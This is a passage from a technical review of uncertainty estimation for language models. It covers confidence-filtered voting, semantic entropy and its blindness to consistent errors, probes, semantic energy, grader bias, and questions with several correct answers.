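To save computation, another version first runs 16 complete attempts and uses them to set a confidence threshold. It then stops any later attempt whose average confidence over the latest 2,048 tokens falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME, the stricter setting reduced the tokens generated from 323 million to 49 million (still about 1.6 million per problem), while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

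Other teams have mostly found smaller gains in accuracy. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) sampled 128 attempts per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that DeepConf-style rules barely changed the accuracy of majority voting. A small network trained on up to the last 2,048 confidence values of each attempt did better, but it needed labelled attempts. The averages in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) imply that weighting votes by mean confidence gains about 0.6 points over majority voting, and that the version that filters attempts by their confidence at the end gains 3.7 points. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found that accuracy on web-browsing tasks rose from 43.2% to 43.8%.

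Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, offer a reason voting sometimes helps so little. A vote can correct a mistake only if most of the attempts don't share it, and training on right and wrong answers made the attempts more alike. During training of Llama 3.1 8B, single-attempt accuracy rose from 30.0% to 38.9%, but the correlation between errors rose from 0.28 to 0.46. Majority-vote accuracy peaked at 58.5% and then fell to 51.5%. Filtering by confidence added about half a percentage point in three of their four groups of voters, and nothing for the fully trained model, whose errors were the most correlated.

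### Average gains and worst cases

Nearly all these results are averages, and an average can improve while a system gets worse on some questions. A method makes a system more robust only if it reduces errors where the system is weakest, including confident errors.

In the DeepConf table, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT fell by 4 points after filtering. HMMT has only 30 problems, so this is little more than one problem on average, but Fu and colleagues think the likely cause is overconfidence in wrong answers. If 60% of the attempts at a problem are right but the most confident tenth are mostly wrong, keeping only that tenth turns a correct majority into an incorrect one. Keeping the top 90% of attempts instead gave 92.9% accuracy, the same as an ordinary majority vote.

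In Pishehvar and colleagues' results on school arithmetic, the cascade handed 140 problems over to the large model. Their published rates imply that the large model corrected about 45 of the small model's answers and spoiled about 6 that had been right, a net gain of about 39. The cascade kept the small model's answers to the other 110 problems because their entropy was low. About 36 of those answers, or a third, were wrong, and handing over the uncertain questions did nothing to correct them.

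While the system is running, an operator can't count these errors or the correct answers that the large model replaces with wrong ones, because doing so requires knowing which answers are correct. To find out how common each is, the operator has to check a sample that includes both confident and doubtful answers.

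## Whether agreement among answers is evidence of truth

Wrong answers with low entropy, like those the school-arithmetic cascade kept, are the main objection to the view that disagreement among samples reveals errors. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering, because they group a model's outputs without any information about which group is right. In an example from their conference slides, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" three times. A score based on agreement rates this answer as safe, although the capital is Canberra.

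### The clustering argument

Semantic entropy is the clearest example of a measure of agreement, since it groups the answers and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. Other methods link similar answers in a network and estimate the number of groups from its eigenvalues. Both kinds of score depend only on how the answers relate to one another, so a model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital gets the same score as one that always gives the correct answer, Canberra.

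Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. They plotted the internal activations of Qwen2.5 32B (2024) and found that answers with high and low P(True) formed separate groups. This part of the argument is weaker because the model computes P(True) from those activations, so some separation is expected, and the plot doesn't show whether the groups match right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues exempt token entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and probes trained on labelled answers from their critique.

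The same team found little overlap between the questions ranked most uncertain by different scores. They ran the Qwen model on QASC, a set of school science questions, and listed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty under each score. The overlap between two lists is the number of questions on both, divided by the number on at least one. It was 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True), 0.13 for semantic entropy and a network-based score, and 0.22 for the network-based score and P(True). Two random lists would overlap by about 0.05. If each list held 100 questions, the lists for semantic entropy and P(True) would share about 15, compared with 10 by chance.

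An operator who replaced one of these scores with another would therefore withhold mostly different answers. This low overlap is hard to reconcile with the claim that the methods all do the same thing, but it doesn't show that any of the scores ranks errors badly, because two scores can each catch errors that the other misses.

### The reply: semantic entropy was meant for arbitrary errors

Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy only for detecting confabulations, and wrote that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". They also treated their AUROC as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the errors in their tests include consistent ones, which the method can't catch.

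A related defence is that an uncertainty score should reflect what the model believes. If a model has learned from bad data that Sydney is Australia's capital, a faithful score should indicate high confidence, and the fault is in the model. Chen and colleagues accept that such a score is useful for research. But they reply that researchers nearly always evaluate these scores by how well they predict wrong answers, and that users also rely on them to do this.

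Both sides agree that semantic entropy misses consistent errors, so its practical value depends on how common those errors are. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions, and its ten samples all agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Unanimous answers are then right 90% of the time (0.56/0.62), so agreement is strong evidence. If the samples instead all agree on 60% of the questions the model gets wrong, unanimous answers are right only 76% of the time, about six points above the model's overall accuracy.

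### How often unanimous answers are wrong

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct figures in *Semantic Energy*, where they looked separately at questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Their results imply that 25% of the unanimous answers to trivia questions were wrong for Qwen3-8B and 14% for ERNIE-21B-A3B, both 2025 models. On a set of short factual questions in Chinese, the figures were 44% and 23%.

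In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as consistent if all fifteen sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Larger models made fewer errors overall and far fewer inconsistent ones, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly with model size, so consistent errors made up a growing share of the total.

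The count of consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and a right one 0.2, each as a single token. At temperature 1, fifteen samples would all give the wrong answer 4% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all fifteen samples would give it 40% of the time. Some of the errors counted as consistent would therefore look inconsistent at temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used.

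The table shows how well several scores separated right answers from each kind of error, measured by AUROC. Each range covers two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
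| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The first row follows almost entirely from the definition of a consistent error. An error counts as consistent only if the samples agree, so its semantic entropy is close to zero and no correct answer can score much lower. The probe results are more informative. The probes also did worse on consistent errors, so using labelled outcomes reduces the problem but does not remove it.

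The method in the last row relies on different models tending to make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the scores from the two models' probes. This needs one pass through the second model but no more sampled answers. For Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. The larger Llama's probe reached 0.874 alone, so much of that gain came from using a stronger model.

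Evidence on commercial models is more limited. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 (2025) was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The data came from students who ran the model separately and did not record its exact version. The questions were multiple choice, and some of the agreement came from the model's tendency to choose options in certain positions. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

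None of these counts includes the strongest models of late 2026. AA-Omniscience measures how often they answer wrongly, but not how many of those errors they would repeat if asked again.

### Adding a probe to entropy

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (March 2026), Phillips and colleagues tested whether a probe can help catch errors that entropy misses. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). For each question, they computed semantic entropy from ten samples. They also trained a probe on the model's activations just before it began to answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. A small classifier then combined the two scores.

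Qwen3 4B's answers to a substantial fraction of the trivia questions had semantic entropy at or near zero, yet many of these answers were wrong. The probe's scores for these questions varied widely, and it often rated the wrong answers as riskier.

Each cell below gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, the probe and the combination, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
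| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 / 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.64 / 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 / 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.67 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 / 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.57 / 0.63 |

Phillips and colleagues describe the improvement from combining the scores as consistent, but it was more consistent for scores that take less computation than for semantic entropy. Adding the probe to the average surprise of a single answer raised the AUROC in ten of the twelve cases. Adding it to semantic entropy did so in only five, all with Qwen or Gemma, and for Llama and Ministral the combination was worse on every dataset. This may be because the combining classifier was trained on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its own training questions than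 on new ones, so the classifier may have given it too much weight. Each test set had only about 150 questions, and many of the differences are within the margin of error.

The case for combining the scores is stronger at strict error limits. With Ministral on BioASQ, none of the entropy-based scores could reduce the error rate among answers below about 15% unless the system abstained on nearly everything. When the researchers tuned a threshold to a stricter target, the actual error rate on new questions stayed well above that target. The combined scores reduced the error rate below 15% and kept it closer to the targets. This fits the idea that consistent errors are among the last to be filtered out as a threshold tightens. But adding the probe to semantic entropy brought the actual error rate closer to the target in only five of the twelve cases.

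MedicalQA was the clearest exception. The models answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly, so the probe had few correct answers to train on. For Ministral, adding the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.63.

### Where in the network uncertainty shows

A probe can distinguish answers with the same wording because a model's activations carry more information than its text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes four points at which a method can measure uncertainty. The first is the updates that the network's components write, and the second is the hidden state, which is the sum of those updates. The third is the token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden state, and the fourth is how often each meaning appears, which depends on those probabilities. Each step from one point to the next can lose information but can't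 add any.

To measure the loss, they trained classifiers to predict errors from the last point alone, the sampled answers, and then added the earlier points one at a time. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.871 with features from twenty sampled answers. It rose to 0.884 with token probabilities, 0.908 with hidden states and 0.910 with component updates. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.882 to 0.900. These gains are small, so most of what these classifiers could learn about errors was already present in the twenty answers. Hidden states helped most on errors made with high confidence, which are the ones at issue here.

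### Semantic energy

Part of the loss happens when the model turns its raw scores for the candidate tokens, called logits, into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. If two tokens have logits of 20 and 15, their probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits.

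Semantic energy uses the overall level of the logits, which this division removes. Ma and colleagues sample several answers and group them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They then average the logits of the tokens the model chose and reverse the sign, so that high logits mean low energy and low risk. In the example, the first token has an energy of −20 and the second −10, although both have a probability of 0.993. The idea is that logits tend to be higher on material that resembles the training data.

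When all the samples agree, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.50. Semantic energy reached 0.67 and 0.62 for Qwen3-8B on the Chinese and trivia questions, and 0.59 and 0.66 for ERNIE. Over all questions, including those with disagreement, semantic energy raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06.

Semantic energy extracts some information from identical answers, which meets the narrowest form of the objection but not the broader one. An AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 leaves most of the problem unsolved, and the score still comes entirely from the model. If the training text often repeats a misconception, the wrong answer may have high logits too. Ma and colleagues also point out that the training loss doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount, so the level of the logits depends on how training began and on other constraints. A score that works for one model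 may therefore fail for another.

### How training changes the spread of answers

Agreement among a model's answers can be good evidence of truth before fine-tuning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the share of answers that had the most common meaning with how often that meaning was correct. For base models, which have only learned to predict text, the two figures were close, so when 70% of the samples agreed, their answer was right about 70% of the time.

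They explain this through the training loss. Suppose that, on a group of questions, a model gives its most common meaning 70% probability, but that meaning is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning would reduce the loss, so training should already have made this improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which meaning it will give. That is easier when the answer is a word or a sentence than when it follows a long chain of reasoning.

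The experiments matched this prediction. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any format, and nearly all deployed models have had such training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to a question's wording than the base version was, so repeating a question in identical words may miss some of a fine-tuned model's uncertainty.

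Training on right and wrong answers can also make errors more alike, as Williams and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 8B. Althoubi separated the effect of written reasoning from that of training by testing Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times.

With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten pairings of model and benchmark. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement still ranked right answers above wrong ones well, though slightly less well than without reasoning. On the other four benchmarks, its AUROC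 fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one.

A developer could instead train a model so that its samples agree mainly when they are right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that reinforces agreement on correct answers but not on incorrect ones. Training this way requires reference answers, so agreement would no longer be an unsupervised signal.

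### When the grader makes a method look better

All of these figures depend on the answers having been marked correctly. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of the words it shares in order with the reference, was above 0.3. The wrong answer "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" would pass, because three of its four words match the correct sentence. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that moving such a threshold changes which uncertainty method performs best. Language models used as judges also make mistakes, although this need not be a serious problem for short factual answers. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of their judge's decisions by hand and disagreed with one.

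The judge's mistakes do more damage when they depend on the length of an answer. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and 80 of each are right. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC is 0.50. If the judge wrongly rejects 20 of the correct long answers, the AUROC of length rises to 0.62. Any score that increases with length, such as total surprise, will appear to detect the model's errors when it is predicting the judge's mistakes. Althoubi credits Santilli and colleagues (2025) with proving that such shared bias distorts rankings by AUROC.

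Length can also be a real sign of error, since hard problems tend to need longer solutions. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on one set of mathematics problems with exact marking of final answers. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, but this fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. A new score should therefore predict errors better than length does before anyone credits it with measuring uncertainty.

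Multiple-choice questions distort results in the other direction, because some guesses are right by luck and no score can predict which ones. Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of four-option science questions correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, about half of its right answers were lucky, and even a perfect measure of its knowledge would have an AUROC of only 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, so comparing it with a maximum of 1 makes it look worse than it is.

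### A test that would settle the dispute

Chen and colleagues propose fixing a low rate of false alarms, such as wrongly flagging one correct answer in a thousand, and measuring the share of errors a score catches at that rate. They would start with problems that a program can mark, such as code with tests or mathematics with a fixed answer, and repeat the measurement over a range of temperatures. These changes would remove the unreliable judge and prevent researchers from reporting only their best settings.

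The test should also report separately on the questions where all of a model's samples agree. It should first give the share of these unanimous answers that are wrong. If that share is 1% for current frontier models, Farquhar and colleagues' limited claim is enough for many uses. If it is closer to the 14% to 44% that Ma and colleagues' results imply for smaller models, agreement needs support from another source. The test should then compare how many of these errors three methods catch at the same false-alarm rate: semantic energy, a probe trained on other subjects, and a second model. For a rate of one false alarm per thousand, the test needs at least 1,000 correct unanimous answers, and several times as many to measure the rate with any precision.

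## Whether ignorance can be told apart from a question with many answers

Consistent errors make a model's answers look more reliable than they are. When a question has several right answers, however, a well-informed model may vary its answers and look as if it were guessing. Tomov and colleagues argue that no score computed from the answers alone can reliably tell such variety from ignorance. They explain why entropy works on ordinary test questions and why that explanation fails when several answers are right.

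### Why entropy works when one answer is right

When a question has one right answer, epistemic uncertainty is the surprisal of that answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems that connect this quantity to entropy.

According to the first, high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. A model that spreads its probability widely can't give any answer a high probability, including the right one. If there are three possible answers and the entropy is at least 1 nat, no answer can have a probability above 0.55. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least −ln 0.55, or 0.60 nats, whichever answer is right.

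The theorem for low entropy is weaker. If the entropy is 0.33 nats or less, one answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.11 nats. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of 0.1 or less, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.30 nats. Entropy can't show which case applies. But a model that does well on average can't be confidently wrong very often, because each such error costs at least 2.30 nats:

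share of confident answers that are wrong ≤ average epistemic uncertainty / (2.30 × share of questions with low entropy)

If the average is 0.3 nats and 80% of questions have low entropy, at most 16% of the confident answers are wrong. If the average is 1 nat, the limit rises to 54%, which is a weak guarantee. An operator needs questions with known answers to measure the average, and consistent errors raise it. The theorem is therefore compatible with the high error rates that Ma and colleagues' results imply for unanimous answers.

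The first theorem also applies to ensembles, because the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. High mutual information therefore also implies high epistemic uncertainty.

### Why it can't work when several answers are right

The impossibility proof compares two cases for any distribution a model might produce over K answers. In the first, the true distribution is identical to the model's, so the KL divergence is zero. In the second, the only right answer is the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the KL divergence is at least ln K. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, and so is any score computed from it.

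For the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", Tomov and colleagues estimate the true distribution as 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matches it has an entropy of 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three answers, and no epistemic uncertainty. If the model gives the same three probabilities when asked which component a fire blanket cuts off, its entropy is still 1.09 nats, but its epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.29, or 1.24 nats, because the right answer is oxygen.

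A model that always answers "fuel" to the original question has an entropy of zero, so by that measure it looks safer than the model that matches the true distribution. But its KL divergence from the true distribution is infinite, because it gives two of the right answers no probability. Tomov and colleagues avoid an infinite value by giving each missing answer a probability of 0.01, which makes the divergence about 1.9 nats.

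Mutual information can mislead in the same way. If three models are each certain of a different component, their mutual information is 1.10 nats, the highest possible value, even though their average prediction, one third for each component, is within 0.01 nats of the true distribution. The high value is misleading only about the average, however. Each model alone is about 2 nats from the true distribution, and their disagreement correctly reflects that.

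The problem arises because the number of right answers is unknown. If an operator knew that all K answers were right and equally likely, low entropy would indicate ignorance, and the operator could reverse the score. The proof also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the score is misleading on real questions. Measuring that requires questions whose true answer distributions are known.

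### Counting facts in Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues built two such datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, by adding true distributions to existing questions. The questions in MAQA* come from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), which collected 2,042 questions with several right answers each. Those in AmbigQA* come from AmbigQA, the dataset on which Hou and colleagues tested clarifications.

A language model rewrote each question to ask for a single answer and picked out a keyword. A program then searched 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those that contained both the keyword and a candidate answer. Gemma 3 12B (2025) checked whether each passage stated the fact, because a passage such as "Steve Jobs was the CEO of Apple" contains both names without stating who founded the company. The team used each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its true probability. For the fire triangle,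 the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. After dropping questions in which any right answer had a count of zero, the team had 468 questions in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*, with average entropies of 1.11 and 0.64 nats.

They then measured how often a score ranks two questions in the same order as their true epistemic uncertainty does, so 0.5 is chance level, as with AUROC. The table gives the results for the base version of Gemma 3 12B. The ensemble combines it with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, both from 2024.

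| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Tomov and colleagues call the results on their datasets close to random. That description fits MAQA* but is too harsh for AmbigQA*, where many questions have true distributions that strongly favour one answer. Iterative prompting, a method designed for questions with several answers, did only slightly better than semantic entropy on MAQA*. On the questions with the highest aleatoric uncertainty, some scores tended to rate the models as more ignorant where they knew more, as expected from the argument about reversing the score.

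The impossibility proof doesn't cover probes, because a probe uses the model's activations instead of its answer distribution. Tomov and colleagues conclude from their results that the activations hold no further information about epistemic uncertainty. But they trained each MAQA* probe on only about 312 questions, and a stronger probe might find more.

The contrast was sharper in larger models. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. High entropy does indicate ignorance in a small model, which often knows none of the right answers and guesses widely, but a large model is more likely to know several right answers.

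### Whether text frequency is the right truth

These results depend on treating the frequency of a fact in Wikipedia as its true probability. The rationale is that language models learn to predict text, so a perfect model should reproduce the frequencies in its training data. Tomov and colleagues also found that models came closer to the estimated distributions on facts that Wikipedia mentions more often. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies as training data grow without limit.

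The counts seem stable. Two other collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar distributions. Semantic entropy for Gemma scored 0.55 with RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile, compared with 0.55 with Wikipedia. Allowing for random error in the counts lowered the score slightly, to between 0.50 and 0.55.

But stable counts don't show that a reliability score should track frequency. The model that always answers "fuel" has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.9 nats by this measure, yet it is completely reliable for someone who asked for one component, because its answer is always correct. A patient asking the type 2 diabetes question would hardly want a model to suggest drugs in proportion to how often Wikipedia mentions them. Matching the frequencies matters more if the system needs information about all the alternatives, for example to list them.

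### When any right answer counts

Goloburda and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting any right answer. Their dataset pairs 539 questions that have one right answer with 539 versions that have several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They adapted the questions from MAQA, and human annotators checked them. The table shows each model's accuracy and the AUROC of two scores. The first figure is for questions with one right answer, and the second is for questions with several.

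| Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 69% → 76% | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.69 → 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 69% → 77% | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (2024) | 65% → 71% | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 88% → 85% | 0.85 → 0.65 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 95% → 92% | 0.73 → 0.62 | 0.92 → 0.63 |

For the three smaller models, semantic entropy remained useful on questions with several answers, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81. On MAQA*, where many of the questions have the same origin, the instruction-tuned versions of these models scored 0.53 to 0.55. The two tests differ in other ways, but most of the small models' drop probably comes from judging them against text frequencies.

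For the two larger models, the decline is large even when any right answer counts as correct. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the right answers and keep repeating it, while a large model alternates between several. The GPT-4.1 figures are imprecise because the model made only 28 errors on one set and 44 on the other, but newer models show the same pattern. For the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the researchers used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score rejects answers no better than chance and 1 if it ranks them perfectly. For a score based on a network of similar answers, the ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.41 with GPT-5.4 and from 0.51 to 0.31 with GPT-5.6. For a count of distinct meanings, it fell from 0.34 to −0.03 with GPT-5.6, which is no better than chance.

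Underspecified questions caused a different failure because the models usually picked one reading and stuck to it, which made their answers agree and their uncertainty look low. For Gemma, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.80 to 0.73 when such questions were added to those with one right answer and every answer to the underspecified questions was counted as an error. An operator may therefore see high entropy on a clear question with several answers, and miss an underspecified question because its entropy is low.

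Incomplete answer lists could explain some of the decline, since a grader would mark a correct answer wrong if it was missing from the list. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tried to rule this out with 12,000 questions on topics where experts could check complete lists. They varied the number of correct answers while changing the wording little, for example by asking for one person who won a given award within a shorter or longer span of years.

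As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B (2024) rose from 48% to 62%, but its average confidence, measured by agreement among samples, fell from 51% to 36%. This matters most when a system applies the same threshold to questions with one right answer and questions with several. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.79 on questions with one right answer and 0.73 on an equal mixture of questions with one, two, four and six, still well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

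Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers without rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose a model gives acetaminophen a probability of 0.3 and ibuprofen 0.6 when asked for a headache drug. The sum is 0.9, so the model counts as confident. A model without the relevant knowledge would spread its probability over many answers, and a few samples would cover only a little of it. On the mixture, this score reached an AUROC of 0.77, slightly above the 0.75 for simple agreement. However, the impossibility proof still applies to it. A model gets a sum of 1 whether it splits its probability evenly between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D or between Elsa and Anna.

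### Asking for every answer at once

Before these studies, Yang and colleagues had reported that entropy and agreement among responses still gave useful estimates of a model's ignorance on MAQA. For Mistral 7B (2023), the AUROC of entropy on factual questions was 0.690 with one right answer and 0.687 with several. The probability of the most likely token had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.52. For Qwen1.5 7B (2024), however, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.64, and on commonsense tasks entropy performed close to chance for both models.

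This need not contradict Tomov and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues had the models list all the right answers and computed the entropy of the first token of each answer. A well-informed model asked for all the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent* should name the same three people every time. The complete list is the one right response, apart from its order, so variation is again a sign that the model is unsure.

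A system might use this by asking the model for every answer and showing the user only one or two. This would work only for questions that have a short, complete list of answers. Yang and colleagues also found that, on reasoning tasks, models became overconfident after giving their first answer.

### Predicting ambiguity separately

Another approach keeps the existing scores and adds an estimate of whether the question has several plausible answers. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, train one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another to predict them on unambiguous ones. A separate classifier estimates the probability a that the question is ambiguous, and the system combines the two predictions:

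error score = (1 − a) × score from the unambiguous network + a × score from the ambiguous network

High entropy can then be a warning on one question but not on another. One of their examples is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Both 256 and 21 are acceptable answers, since the game stops getting harder after level 21. A predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance that the model's answer was wrong. A related version of their method, which adjusts a single error score for ambiguity, put the chance near zero, and the answer was right.

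The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3 14B (2025) with the two-network method. "True labels" means the system knew which questions the dataset marks as ambiguous. For TriviaQA, a language model supplied those labels and marked only about a sixth of the questions as underspecified.

| Scores used | Dataset | Without ambiguity | With predicted ambiguity | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
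| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Iterative prompting | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| Six scores combined | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Six scores combined | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains for semantic entropy are substantial, but predictions oddly helped more than the true labels. The classifier's AUROC for ambiguity was only 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. That can hardly explain the result for iterative prompting, where true labels made no useful difference and predictions nearly tripled the ratio. More likely, the classifier also detects other signs that an answer is wrong, and a predictor with only one score lacks this information.

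The combined scores are therefore a fairer test of what ambiguity itself contributes. True labels added 0.020 to them on AmbigQA and almost nothing on TriviaQA. Even these gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for the final results. On a third dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, true labels raised the ratio from 0.50 to 0.97, but the graders accepted both "yes" and "no" on the ambiguous questions, so the label alone showed that any answer to them would be marked correct.

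Predicting ambiguity can improve a weak uncertainty score with little extra computation, but a developer needs questions labeled for ambiguity to train the predictor. This improvement doesn't yet show that a system can tell ignorance apart from a question with many answers.

### Information that could escape the proof

The impossibility proof applies only to scores computed from the probabilities of single answers. A system that also reads the question can use its wording, since a phrase such as "one component of" suggests that several answers are right. But the wording doesn't show whether the model knows those answers.

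Pairs of answers could distinguish ignorance from a question with many answers, if the model has been trained on such pairs, as in Johnson and colleagues' method. When the question asks for a component of the fire triangle, there are three right answers and the second answer doesn't depend on the first, so all nine pairs are possible. The question about the fire blanket has only one right answer, so both answers in a pair must match, and a model that doesn't know the right one should put all its probability on the three matching pairs. The probabilities of the first answer can be 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 for both questions, but the mutual information between the two answers is zero for the first question and 1.09 nats for the second. Iterative prompting tests for the same dependence between answers without this training, which may be why it helped so little on MAQA*.

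Evidential deep learning, which Tomov and colleagues also recommend, has the model output a distribution over possible answer distributions. In one common form, the model gives each answer a positive number that works like a count of evidence. The numbers 35, 36 and 29 represent fairly high confidence that the true probabilities are near 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The numbers 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 give the same average prediction, but they mean that the true probabilities probably favour one answer strongly, with little indication of which one.

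A model can't learn from ordinary training data which of these to output. If each question comes with a single answer, the probability of that answer depends only on the average, which is the same for both. Two answers per question make the difference detectable, because they would match 34% of the time under the first set of numbers and 67% under the second.

Tomov and colleagues suggest training on joint answers or with evidential methods, but they tested neither on their datasets. Both methods need independent answers to the same question, and such data remain scarce. A developer could draw pairs of answers at random from the Wikipedia counts, but the model would then learn how often Wikipedia mentions each answer, which may not be what its users need.

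## Whether a guarantee survives deployment

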